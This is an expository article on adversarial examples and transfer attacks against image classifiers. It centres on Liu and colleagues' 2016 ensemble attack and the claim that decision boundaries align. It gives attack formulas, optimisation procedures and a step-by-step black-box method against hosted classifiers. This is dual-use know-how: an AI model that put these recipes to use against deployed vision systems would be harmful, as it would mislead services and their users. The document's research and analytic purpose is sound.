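# Model-ensemble attacks on image classifiers and the claim that decision boundaries align

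## Adversarial examples and transfer between models before late 2016

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, although a person would still label it correctly. For a photograph, the change is typically a faint pattern of noise spread over the whole image. An adversarial example built on one neural network often fools others too, which researchers call transfer. Transfer matters for security because it lets an attacker fool a system whose workings are secret. An ensemble attack raises the chance of transfer by optimising one image against several networks at once. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) introduced this attack. It also reported that the decision boundaries of different networks align, and offered this as a partial explanation of transfer. Both ideas drew on three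 years of earlier research, most of it on small images of handwritten digits.

### From pixels to labels

An image classifier takes a grid of numbers as input. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, for a total of 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 255. This is a common input size for networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs usually sorted into 1,000 classes.

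The layers of a convolutional network slide small windows of weights across the grid. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds the products. Each window thus produces a map of where a local pattern occurs, such as an edge at a certain angle. Later layers process these maps in the same way, and pooling layers shrink them. Simple non-linear functions between the layers keep the network from reducing to one linear formula. The last layer outputs a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum over all classes. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability.

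A loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. The usual choice for classifiers is the cross-entropy, which for an image x with correct label y comes to

J(x, y) = −log p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the network gives to y. The loss is near zero when that probability is near one, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing derivatives through a network's layers, gives the gradient of the loss: a list of the rates at which the loss would change if each quantity rose a little. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, holding the images fixed. An attacker holds the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the image, which has one entry for each of the 150,528 pixel values.

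An image can be treated as a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions. The points that a network gives the same label form a decision region, and the surface where the label changes is a decision boundary. An adversarial example lies just across a boundary from the original image. It transfers if it also falls outside a second network's region for the correct label, so transfer depends on where the two networks' boundaries lie around the image.

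### Building an adversarial example

An untargeted attack aims to make the classifier give any wrong label, while a targeted attack, which is harder, aims for one chosen wrong label, the target label. The distinction matters more on ImageNet than on digits because many ImageNet classes are similar. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) pointed out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that an untargeted attack may merely change the label from one breed of sled dog to another.

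In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target model's parameters and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know the parameters and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology still uses both terms as headings in its taxonomy of attacks (NIST, 2025). Transfer lets an attacker use a white-box method in a black-box attack. The attacker builds the image on a surrogate model whose parameters are known, then submits it to the unseen target model.

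The simplest recipe is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and the sign function reduces each entry to +1 or −1. Every pixel value therefore moves by the same amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss were exactly linear over that distance, no other change limited to ε per pixel value would raise it more. To target a label t, the attacker instead subtracts ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, t)), which makes t more probable.

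Because real losses are not linear, the gradient computed at the original image soon becomes inaccurate as the image changes. Kurakin and colleagues took many small steps instead, recomputing the gradient at each one. After each step they clipped every pixel value to within ε of the original and to the legal range from 0 to 255. They changed each value by 1 per step and took 20 steps for ε = 16. On Inception v3, an ImageNet network, the iterated method caused more errors than the single step for ε below 48. They kept ε to 16 or less in their remaining experiments, reasoning that people see such changes as slight noise or don't notice them.

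### Two measures of change

The limit ε is a perturbation budget under one particular measure, the maximum change per pixel value. Liu and colleagues used another, the root mean square deviation (RMSD):

RMSD = √( Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² / N )

where N is the number of pixel values. Both measures here use the scale from 0 to 255. RMSD is a kind of average, so it can never exceed the maximum: if no value moves by more than 8, the RMSD is at most 8. It reaches 8 only when every value moves by the full amount, which a fast gradient sign step comes close to doing. The reverse does not hold. Moving one of 150,528 values by 255 gives an RMSD of only about 0.66.

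Liu and colleagues' transferable images from 2016 had average RMSDs from about 17 to 31. An image with an RMSD of 17 has at least one pixel value that changed by 17 or more, and most later studies cap the maximum change at 16 or 8. The 2016 perturbations would exceed those caps, so their success rates are not directly comparable with later ones.

### The discovery of transfer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered adversarial examples in deep networks and reported in the same paper that they transfer. For an image x and a target label t, they looked for the smallest perturbation r that would produce t. They did this by minimising

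c·|r| + loss(x + r, t)

while keeping the pixels in the legal range, and searched over the constant c, which sets the price of a larger change. On AlexNet, an early convolutional network for ImageNet, the perturbations had an average RMSD of 1.7, too small to see easily.

They measured transfer only on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, and only between models without convolutional layers. Transfer rates varied widely. Examples built on a network with two hidden layers of 200 units fooled a similar network with layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time, while examples built on the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time.

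A second experiment split the training images into two halves and trained a network with the same architecture on each. Adversarial examples made for one network caused a 5.9% error rate on the other, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When the researchers enlarged the same perturbations from an RMSD of about 16 to about 25, the error rate rose to 43%, while noise of the larger size caused only 2.7%. A minimal perturbation only just crosses the decision boundary of the network it was made for, and the second network's boundary may lie a little farther out in the same direction. If this is common, it would explain the jump from 5.9% to 43%.

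Szegedy and colleagues had no firm explanation. They suggested that adversarial examples are so improbable that they never appear among test images, yet so densely scattered that one lies near every image, as rational numbers lie near every real number.

### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues objected that such pockets could hardly explain transfer, because two separately trained networks would be unlikely to share adversarial examples that occur only at very precise points.

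Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained adversarial examples by starting with a linear model, which multiplies the input by a weight vector w. Adding a perturbation η changes the output by w·η. With η = ε · sign(w), that change equals εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. The change per pixel stays at ε however large the image is, but the effect on the output grows with n, so many tiny changes add up to a large one. They argued that modern networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

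Transfer then follows from two further steps. The direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point, so any perturbation that is large enough and points broadly along the gradient will cause an error. Models trained on the same task also learn similar weights, because they generalise from the data in similar ways, so a perturbation aligned with one model's weights is roughly aligned with another's.

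Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST by building adversarial examples on a deep network and passing them to two shallow models, a linear softmax classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds to an input's distance from stored points and is far from linear. When the deep network and the linear model both misclassified an example, they predicted the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and the RBF network. The gap favours the linear account, but 54.3% is still far above the roughly 11% expected from random choice among nine wrong digits. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the RBF network must have a strong linear component of its own, which makes their hypothesis harder to refute. They conceded that the hypothesis did not explain every shared mistake.

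The same paper contains an early experiment similar to the ensemble attack, though it was meant to test a defence. To see whether averaging networks would protect against adversarial examples, Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks on MNIST and combined them. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of examples designed against all twelve networks and 87.9% of those designed against a single member. They did not test the examples on a network outside the twelve. The perturbation was also large, with ε set to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 64 out of 255. They defended this choice by noting that MNIST pixels are nearly all ink or blank, so people can still read the digits.

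Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, disputed the argument from dimension. The effect of the perturbation grows with n, but so does the output w·x, so their ratio stays the same. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 to 200 pixels a side, trained linear classifiers at both sizes, and found that fooling them took about the same change per pixel. They also built a toy problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. In their view, adversarial examples arise when a boundary lies close to the data and is tilted along a direction in which the training images hardly vary.

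Later evidence counts against the premise of linearity, and so against the linear explanation of why adversarial examples exist. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of the input space and bend where regions meet. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its fast gradient sign example lie in different regions, with more bends along the line between them than along a random one. This finding is less decisive about transfer, which requires only that different models share directions in which the loss rises, linearly or not.

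### Attacks on hosted services

Until 2016 the experimenters had trained or downloaded both models themselves. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked classifiers on commercial servers with nothing but the labels those servers returned. Their method trains a surrogate to imitate the target:

1. Collect a small set of images, such as ten of each digit, and ask the target model to label them.
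2. Train a surrogate on those labels.
3. For each image, use the surrogate's gradient to make a new image in a direction where its output changes quickly. This doubles the set.
4. Ask the target for labels again, retrain, and repeat. Six rounds turn 100 images into 6,400.
5. Build adversarial examples on the surrogate with the fast gradient sign method and submit them to the target.

A network hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the resulting images. When the researchers started from digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, the surrogate labelled 67% of test digits correctly, but MetaMind's network misclassified 78.72% of its adversarial examples. Models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of adversarial examples, after only 800 queries each.

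These figures should be discounted somewhat. The researchers had uploaded MNIST to all three services to train the models, so they knew the task and the data. The perturbation budget was 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 77 out of 255. Amazon's model turned out to be logistic regression, a linear classifier.

Papernot and colleagues attributed the transfer to the two models having "similar decision boundaries", which anticipates the 2016 alignment claim. The similarity came partly from their set-up, since the surrogate had learned from the target's labels. They measured the signs of the gradients, and a statistical test ruled out that the surrogate's signs were independent of the target's. But higher test scores did not go with higher transfer rates, as the surrogate with the lowest score transferred at 75.74% and the one with the highest at 61.17%.

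In a follow-up, *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) compared several kinds of classifier on MNIST. Adversarial examples transferred between logistic regressions trained on separate data more than 94% of the time, and between neural networks at least 49% of the time. Examples built on a logistic regression fooled a decision tree 87.42% of the time. In the comparison across kinds of model, neural networks were the hardest to fool, with error rates from 0.82% to 38.27% depending on which kind of model the examples were built on.

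### The gap at ImageNet scale

Nearly all of this evidence came from MNIST, with some from CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and from a set of traffic signs at 32 by 32 pixels. The first large test on ImageNet found low transfer rates. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, took 10,000 images that eight convolutional networks all classified correctly, and built fast gradient sign examples with the smallest step that changed the surrogate's label. Of the examples built on VGG-16, 29% fooled the closely related VGG-19. The rates between two versions of GoogLeNet were about 13% and 14%, and transfer between dissimilar architectures was generally lower.

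The perturbations were tiny. For one photograph of a tiger shark, perturbed along the raw gradient, the published figures convert to an RMSD of 0.04 on VGG-16 and 0.43 on the much deeper ResNet-152. Rozsa and colleagues thought that examples from the deeper networks transferred better because their perturbations were stronger, which agrees with the effect of stretching on MNIST. They also objected to the black-box attacks of Papernot's group, arguing that images with visible changes should not count as adversarial. Much of the apparent conflict between high and low transfer rates therefore comes from differences in the allowed perturbation size.

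*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), released the same month, reported a more favourable result. It described single patterns of noise that fool a network when added to almost any natural image, and that also fool other networks. The paper attributed these patterns to correlations between different parts of a network's decision boundary. It tested only untargeted transfer. Before Liu and colleagues' paper, nobody had studied whether an image that made one ImageNet model give a chosen wrong label would make another give the same label.

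## November 2016: attacking several networks at once

Liu and colleagues downloaded five networks already trained on ImageNet. ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 share one design and differ mainly in their number of layers, which is the number in each name. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet each have a different design. The five networks correctly labeled between 68% and 75% of ImageNet's validation images, which are not used in training.

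The researchers randomly chose 100 of these images that all five networks classified correctly. For each image, they picked by hand a target label far in meaning from the correct one, such as "window screen" for a viaduct or "sea lion" for a pug. They scored untargeted attacks by the target model's remaining accuracy, so a lower score meant a more successful attack. They scored targeted attacks by the share of images that the target model gave the target label.

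### One surrogate at a time

For an untargeted attack on a single surrogate, they searched for an image x′ that minimised

−log(1 − p(y | x′)) + λ·d(x, x′)

Here d is the RMSD between the two images, and λ sets how heavily distortion is penalised. The first term shrinks as the correct label becomes less probable. The search used Adam, an optimiser normally used to train networks. For each pixel value, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. The size of each step therefore depends mostly on the chosen learning rate and little on the gradient's size.

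The distortion term turned out to be unnecessary. When Adam started from the original image, it found adversarial examples nearby even with λ at 0. Liu and colleagues left λ at 0 in all their optimisation experiments and adjusted the distortion through the learning rate. A rate of 0.125 gave an average RMSD of 1.2 to 1.6. Those images always fooled the surrogate, but the other networks still classified 84% to 100% of them correctly. A rate of 4, with 100 steps, raised the RMSD to about 23 and cut the other networks' accuracy to between 5% and 39%. (In their text they put the lowest single-surrogate figure at 12%, but their table has 5% for images built on VGG-16 and tested on GoogLeNet.)

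Random noise with about the same RMSD left accuracy between 67% and 86%, so the size of the change explains only a minority of the errors. A single step along the raw gradient, scaled to a similar RMSD, left accuracy between 7% and 25%, so taking 100 steps instead of one made little difference.

The networks also tended to make the same mistakes. When two networks both misclassified an image built on VGG-16, they agreed on the wrong label 13% to 40% of the time, out of 999 possible wrong labels. A few common wrong labels account for some of this agreement, chiefly "jigsaw puzzle", which made up 7% to 15% of each network's predictions. But two networks that drew labels independently at the published frequencies would agree only about 1% or 2% of the time.

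Labels that the attacker chose rarely transferred. For these attacks, the researchers replaced the first term with −log p(t | x′), where t is the target label. The surrogate gave the target label to every image, while the other networks gave it to at most 4%. Raising the RMSD to about 31 increased the highest rate to only 5%. When the researchers counted any image with the target label among a network's five most probable labels, the rate was still at most 11% for every pair of networks.

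These low rates reflect the attacks of the time as well as the networks. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, obtained much higher targeted transfer from single surrogates with three changes:

- They took many more steps than the 20 or fewer that had become customary.
- They resized and padded the image at random before each gradient computation, so that the perturbation did not depend on fine details of one network's response.
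- They replaced the cross-entropy loss with the negative of the target label's logit. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to that logit is p − 1, where p is the target label's probability, so it fades to nothing once the surrogate is nearly certain. The derivative of the new loss is always −1.

Liu and colleagues had already taken 100 steps, so the random resizing probably mattered more than the extra steps. Targeted transfer from one surrogate still depends heavily on which two networks are involved. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) reported that DenseNet-121 assigned the target label to 44.9% of images built on ResNet-50, while Inception v3 did so for only 3.9%. A further round of fine-tuning raised those rates to 66.3% and 13.6%.

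### The ensemble objective and the procedure

In 2016, Liu and colleagues took a different route. They reasoned that an image which stays adversarial for several models is more likely to be adversarial for one more. Given k surrogates, they proposed to find the image x′ that minimises

−log( Σᵢ αᵢ pᵢ(t | x′) ) + λ·d(x, x′)

where pᵢ(t | x′) is the probability that surrogate i gives to the target label, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. The sum is thus a weighted average of the surrogates' probabilities. The untargeted version is analogous, with the aim of making the correct label improbable.

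Their experiments followed a leave-one-out design:

1. Set one of the five networks aside as the target model, and use the other four as surrogates with equal weights.
2. Starting from the original image, compute an Adam update for each surrogate, with a learning rate of 8.
3. Add the four updates together, and add the total to the image.
4. Repeat for 100 steps, by which point the loss has settled, then test the image on all five networks.

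This procedure does not follow the gradient of the stated objective. With λ at 0, that gradient works out as

Σᵢ wᵢ ∇(−log pᵢ), with wᵢ = αᵢpᵢ / Σⱼ αⱼpⱼ

Each surrogate's own gradient is weighted in proportion to the probability that the surrogate already gives the target label. If three surrogates give the target label a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.001, the fourth gets a weight of about 0.0004, so the only network not yet fooled has almost no influence on the combined gradient. With separate Adam updates, the fourth surrogate contributes a step about as large as any other, because Adam rescales each gradient by its own typical size.

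The description leaves open whether each update came from a surrogate's own loss or from its part of the joint objective. The choice makes less difference than it might seem, because Adam's rescaling would remove most of the weighting either way. Later researchers have read the method both ways. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, classed it as averaging the models' predictions, while Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, described it as averaging their losses. The public code, sunblaze-ucb's *transferability-advdnn-pub*, doesn't show which reading is correct, because it supports only GoogLeNet and leaves the ensemble attack for a later update.

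The targeted ensemble images did not always fool the surrogates used to build them. VGG-16 gave the target label to at least 97% of the images built using it, while the other surrogates' rates ranged from 63% to 90%. Liu and colleagues explained that nothing in the objective forces any individual surrogate to predict the target label. This is true of an average of probabilities, which can be fairly high while one surrogate's probability is close to zero. The procedure's separate updates of equal size would push the image toward the target label on each network, so the result fits the stated objective better than the procedure. But VGG-16 may simply be easier to steer, so the uneven rates don't establish which gradient the researchers used.

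### What transferred

The ensemble made targeted transfer possible on all five networks. The table compares it with attacks from single surrogates, for which the targeted column gives the best result among the four possible surrogates and the accuracy column gives the range across them.

| Target model | Target label: best single surrogate (RMSD about 31) | Target label: ensemble of the other four (RMSD about 30) | Accuracy left: single surrogates (RMSD about 23) | Accuracy left: ensemble of the other four (RMSD about 17) |
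|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 5% | 38% | 19–39% | 0% |
| ResNet-101 | 2% | 43% | 13–38% | 1% |
| ResNet-50 | 2% | 46% | 17–34% | 2% |
| VGG-16 | 2% | 24% | 19–21% | 6% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% | 5–18% | at most 6% |

The targeted comparison is fair because the distortions were nearly equal. In the untargeted comparison, the ensemble images did better despite having smaller distortion. Many of the targeted failures were near misses. The target label was among the target model's five most probable labels for 86% to 88% of the images when that model was a ResNet, 51% when it was VGG-16 and 32% when it was GoogLeNet.

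Images made with a single surrogate misled GoogLeNet more often, on average, than any other network, and random noise with an RMSD of about 24 also hurt its accuracy most. Yet it was the hardest network to push towards a chosen label. A network that makes errors easily under distortion can have high untargeted transfer rates without having much in common with the surrogates, so targeted success is a better sign of similarity.

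With 100 images, each percentage point is one image. A rate of 46% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 37% to 56%, and a rate of 11% could reflect one from about 6% to 19%. The differences among the three ResNets therefore mean little, but the gap between them and GoogLeNet is too large to be chance. The same caution applies to Liu and colleagues' observation that adversarial examples made with a single ResNet do not necessarily transfer better to another ResNet. They pointed out that ResNet-50 correctly classified 17% of the images made with VGG-16, compared with 18% and 21% of those made with the other two ResNets.

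Combining networks helped only when the attack took many steps. One-step targeted attacks on the ensemble, at an RMSD of 30 to 31, produced the target label on at most 1% of images, even on the surrogates. One-step targeted attacks on single surrogates had also failed. The researchers attributed this to the attack searching only along one line through the image, which passes through the decision regions of only a few labels. One-step untargeted attacks on the ensemble worked moderately well, reducing the held-out network's accuracy to between 19% and 26% at an RMSD of about 17. The 100-step version reduced it to at most 6% at the same distortion.

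The single step was probably weak partly because the gradients of different networks are nearly perpendicular at the original image. If four gradients are exactly perpendicular and equally long, a step along their sum moves half as far in each gradient's direction as a step of the same length along that gradient alone. Repeated steps let the attack recompute the gradients as the image changes.

### The test on Clarifai.com

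Liu and colleagues then tried their images on Clarifai.com, a commercial service that returned descriptive tags for photographs. They did not know its model or its training data, and its tags differed from ImageNet's labels. Unlike Papernot's group, they used the service only to test finished images, not to train a surrogate on its answers.

The researchers first checked that the tags for the 100 original photographs were correct, then submitted 400 adversarial images, half targeted and half untargeted. In each half, 100 images came from VGG-16 alone and 100 from the ensemble of every network except ResNet-152. For the untargeted images, they reported only that most from both sources transferred.

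Tags unrelated to the true content appeared for 76% of the targeted images from the ensemble, compared with 57% of those from VGG-16. Tags close to the target label appeared for 18% of the ensemble images and 2% of the VGG-16 images. A rose hip with the target "stupa", a Buddhist monument, was tagged "Buddha", "gold" and "temple". The pug with the target "sea lion" was tagged "sea seal" and "ocean".

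The scoring was subjective, as the researchers acknowledged, and they gave no rule for what counts as close. Some of the published examples are hard to judge. A French bulldog with the target "kite", the bird of prey, received the tags "feather" and "wing", but also "pet" and "visuals". A mongoose with the target "maillot", a swimsuit, received "motley", "shape" and "abstract", which could describe the noise itself.

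The ensemble's images were also more distorted, with an average RMSD of 30.7, compared with 23.6 for the targeted images from VGG-16. On the five known networks, random noise caused error rates of 14% to 33% at an RMSD of 23.6, and 21% to 45% at 28. The larger distortion may therefore explain some of the 19-point gap between 57% and 76%, and the paper has no noise test on Clarifai.com to separate its effect from the ensemble's. The gap between 2% and 18% is harder to explain this way. On the known networks, raising a single surrogate's distortion from 23 to 31 had hardly improved the transfer of target labels, and there is no reason to expect random noise to resemble a particular target. So the 18% is stronger evidence than the 76% that the ensemble attack transferred to an unknown system, although it rests on 18 images and a loose standard of success.

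### How much the distortion mattered

Because λ was 0, the attack had no perturbation budget. The distortion depended on the learning rate and the number of steps, and the published RMSDs are averages over images. Dong and colleagues noted that optimisation-based attacks in general cannot explicitly control the distance from the original image. An RMSD of 30 is about 12% of the full range of pixel values. Rozsa and colleagues argued that images with visible changes should not count as adversarial, an objection that applies to the targeted images here.

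The untargeted results can be compared more closely with later work, because Dong and colleagues ran one series of ensemble attacks with the RMSD limited to 16, just below the 2016 figure of 17. They used 1,000 images and six surrogates. When they followed the plain gradient at each step, the images fooled ordinary held-out networks 45% to 65% of the time. When they added momentum, so that each step also followed the accumulated gradients of earlier steps, the rate rose to between 81% and 90%. The corresponding rates in 2016 were 94% to 100%.

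The networks differed between the two studies, so the figures do not isolate one cause, but they suggest that the optimiser contributed to the near-perfect transfer of 2016. Adam's running average of the gradient is a form of momentum. The 2016 comparisons between single surrogates and ensembles avoid this problem because both used Adam.

### The number of networks and their variety

Three of the five networks were ResNets, which makes the average targeted result look better than it would on unfamiliar designs. When the target was a ResNet, the surrogates included the other two ResNets, and target labels transferred in 38% to 46% of cases. The rates fell to 24% for VGG-16 and 11% for GoogLeNet, because no surrogate shared their designs. An attacker who knows nothing about the target model is closer to these last two cases.

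Zhao and colleagues called ensemble tests among similar architectures "easy" and added a test in which the models had little in common. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) used this harder test with ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Inception v3, so each held-out network differed in design from all three surrogates. The standard cross-entropy loss, which Liu and colleagues had used for targeted attacks on single surrogates, performed poorly on this test.

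The 2016 experiments also don't show whether the gain came from using more networks or from using different ones. Liu and colleagues compared one surrogate with four, and never tried two, three, or four of the same family. The variety of surrogates also changed with the target. When a ResNet was held out, the surrogates included three designs, one of them its own, but when VGG-16 or GoogLeNet was held out, they included only two, neither its own. The higher rates on the ResNets could reflect the other ResNets among the surrogates, the wider mixture, or both.

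Yang and colleagues later separated the two factors for untargeted attacks. They used four surrogates each time, limited the change per pixel value to 16, and averaged the success rate over eight target models. The average was 73.3% for four ResNets, 65.6% for four VGG networks, 73.0% for four dual path networks, 76.5% for four DenseNets, and 78.5% for a mixture with one network from each family. VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 were both surrogates and targets, which inflates the results for the VGG and DenseNet families, so the mixture's advantage over those two is probably larger than measured.

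In the same experiment, using three surrogates instead of four lowered the success rate by about five percentage points, to 68.1% for the ResNets and 73.2% for the mixture. With four surrogates, the mixture did about five points better than the ResNets. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) likewise found that attacks improved with more models of each kind and with more kinds. Removing any one kind clearly lowered success against targets of that kind, and even a few surrogates of a kind were worth keeping. The paper advised attackers with few surrogates to mix training methods before architectures, by combining ordinary networks with networks trained to resist adversarial examples. Liu and colleagues had used only ordinary networks, so their experiments could not have compared the two kinds of mixing.

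## November 2016: the claim that decision boundaries align

Liu and colleagues looked for a geometric reason why their images transferred between networks. They mapped how the five networks labelled altered versions of one photograph and measured the angles between the networks' gradients. The maps looked much alike, but the gradients were nearly perpendicular. Both results bear on the claim that the networks' decision boundaries align, meaning they lie close together around the same input.

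### Drawing the maps

Nobody can draw a region in 150,528 dimensions, so the researchers drew a flat slice through one. They started from a photograph of an anemone fish and proceeded as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of VGG-16's loss at the photograph and scale it to a standard length. This gives the horizontal direction, δ₁.
2. Pick a random direction perpendicular to δ₁ and scale it in the same way. This gives the vertical direction, δ₂.
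3. For each pair of coordinates (u, v), build the image x + uδ₁ + vδ₂, where x is the photograph.
4. Give that image to a network and colour the point according to the predicted label. Repeat for the other four networks.

The photograph is at the centre of each map. Moving right initially raises VGG-16's loss as steeply as possible, moving left lowers it, and moving up or down adds noise unrelated to any of the networks. A given point represents the same image on all five maps, so readers can compare them directly. The horizontal direction comes from VGG-16 alone, so if a short move right also changes the other networks' labels, VGG-16's gradient must contain some information about those networks.

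### Similar outlines, different surroundings

On every map, the label "anemone fish" covers only a central patch. Liu and colleagues drew the outlines of the five patches on the same axes, and the curves lay close together. They wrote that the boundaries "align with each other very well" and that this "partially explains why non-targeted adversarial images can transfer among models". They judged the alignment by eye and reported no measurement of the gaps between the curves.

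The patches are narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction, on all five networks. The anemone fish is typical in this respect. Across all 100 images, a single step along VGG-16's gradient caused far more errors on the other networks than random noise of the same size did. This comparison is better evidence of shared directions of weakness among networks than the map is, because it covers many images and includes a control.

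Moving left also leads out of the patches sooner than moving along the random direction, although it should make the correct label more probable. Liu and colleagues attributed this to non-linearity, which makes the gradient change direction as the image changes, so moving left soon stops raising that probability. In a linear model, the loss would keep falling however far the image moved left. The map is therefore evidence against the strict form of the linear explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed.

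Outside the patches, the networks agreed less. To the right, the three ResNets all switched first to the same wrong label, apparently "orange", but VGG-16 and GoogLeNet did not. Farther from the centre, the networks gave different labels to the same image. These differences do not affect an untargeted attack, which succeeds anywhere outside the central patch. A targeted attack succeeds only where the target model has a region for the chosen label, and little in the maps suggests that such regions coincide across networks.

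Few of the 1,000 labels appear on the maps: 9 for ResNet-50, 10 each for VGG-16 and ResNet-152, and 21 each for ResNet-101 and GoogLeNet. Liu and colleagues used this count to support their explanation of why one-step targeted attacks fail. It supports that explanation only loosely, because a one-step targeted attack follows the gradient of the target label's loss, which generally points out of the mapped plane. The count shows roughly how few labels a flat slice contains, but not which labels an attacker would meet along a different line.

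### A plane through an ensemble image

The researchers defined a second plane using the ensemble attack. They built a targeted image from the anemone fish photograph with every network except ResNet-101, and took the difference between the two images as one direction. The other was again a random perpendicular direction. This time they outlined the region where each network predicted the target label.

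The target regions of the four surrogates aligned well. ResNet-101 also had a target region, much smaller than the others but with nearly the same centre.

The agreement among the four surrogates is weak evidence of natural alignment, because the attack searched for an image that all four would give the target label. Only ResNet-101's region offers an independent test. Its position suggests why the ensemble attack works. An image deep inside the regions that several surrogates share is more likely to also fall inside a smaller region with the same centre. But two of the surrogates were closely related to ResNet-101, and it still gave the target label to only 43% of the 100 images. For many images, its target region must therefore be missing or lie elsewhere. The same drawing for GoogLeNet, which assigned the target label to 11% of images when held out, would usually have shown worse alignment.

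### Nearly perpendicular gradients

The angles between gradients seem to contradict the maps. For each of the 100 images, Liu and colleagues computed every network's gradient, scaled the gradients to unit length, and took the dot product of each pair. This gives the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are parallel. Averaged over the images, the cosines ranged from 0.01 to 0.04, or angles of about 87.7 to 89.4 degrees.

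Later measurements gave similar values. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reported an average cosine of 0.024 between surrogates and unseen models for a momentum attack, and 0.032 for a new attack designed partly to increase this similarity. For the momentum attack, the average among the six surrogates themselves was 0.185, but this probably includes each surrogate paired with itself, which always gives a cosine of 1. Without those pairs, the average would be about 0.022.

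VGG-16's gradient, the direction in which its loss rises fastest, is almost perpendicular to ResNet-152's. Yet a step along VGG-16's gradient caused ResNet-152 to misclassify 80% of the images. Liu and colleagues reported both the small cosines between gradients and the aligned decision boundaries without reconciling them. They did conclude that Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, that attacks transfer because different models learn similar weights, fails on ImageNet.

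### Why small cosines still allow transfer

High-dimensional geometry resolves much of the puzzle. The calculations below are not in the 2016 paper. They start from its published cosines.

The cosine between two random directions in N dimensions averages zero and typically deviates from it by about 1/√N, or 0.0026 for N = 150,528. An average cosine of 0.03 is about twelve times that deviation, and even 0.01 is about four times as large.

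This baseline is only a rough guide because neighbouring pixels tend to have related gradients, so an image gradient can vary in fewer independent ways than a random vector. If there were only 1,000 such ways, the cosine of two unrelated gradients would typically deviate from zero by about 0.03 on a single image, but by only about 0.003 when averaged over 100 images, because positive and negative values would mostly cancel. The average cosine was positive for every pair of networks and several times larger than 0.003 for most pairs, so the gradients appear to have a small component in common.

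A small component is enough if the step is long. As long as a network's loss is close to linear, moving the image a distance L raises the loss by

L · ‖g‖ · cos θ

where ‖g‖ is the length of the network's gradient and θ is the angle between that gradient and the direction of movement. With a cosine of 0.02, a step along another network's gradient is 2% as effective as a step along the network's own. The attacker can make up for this by moving 50 times as far.

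The distances in the published experiments make such a detour possible. Rozsa and colleagues moved an image of a tiger shark across ResNet-152's boundary at an RMSD of 0.43 by following that network's own gradient. VGG-16's gradient has a cosine of 0.02 with ResNet-152's, so the same crossing along VGG-16's gradient would take an RMSD of about 21.5 (0.43 / 0.02). The step that fooled ResNet-152 on 80% of images had an RMSD of 23.7.

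The close match is partly luck. The 0.43 figure comes from one photograph, and losses do not stay linear over such distances. The same reasoning fails for random noise. Noise with an RMSD of 36.5 would typically move an image only about 0.09 along ResNet-152's gradient, far short of 0.43, yet it caused errors on 33% of images. The linear calculation therefore underestimates how easily a large change of any kind disrupts a network. It does establish that nearly perpendicular gradients do not prevent transfer when the perturbation is large.

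### The direction of an averaged gradient

One-step ensemble images did not always fool the surrogates used to produce them. At an RMSD of about 17, those surrogates still classified 1% to 17% of the images correctly. Liu and colleagues attributed this too to perpendicular gradients, writing that the ensemble's gradient is "almost orthogonal" to each member's.

This cannot be right for four networks, because the average of k perpendicular gradients of equal length has a cosine of 1/√k with each of them. With four networks the cosine is 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees, and lowering it to 0.1 would take about 100 networks. The single step probably failed on some images because it was so long that the gradients computed at the start no longer applied.

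Averaging also brings the direction closer to the gradient of a network outside the ensemble. If every pair of networks has a cosine of c, the average of k equally long gradients has a cosine with one more network's gradient of

kc / √(k + k(k − 1)c)

With c = 0.03 and k = 4, the cosine is about 0.06, roughly double that for a single surrogate. The networks' shared components add up, while the components specific to each network partly cancel. The gain slows as k grows, and the cosine cannot exceed √c, which is about 0.17 here.

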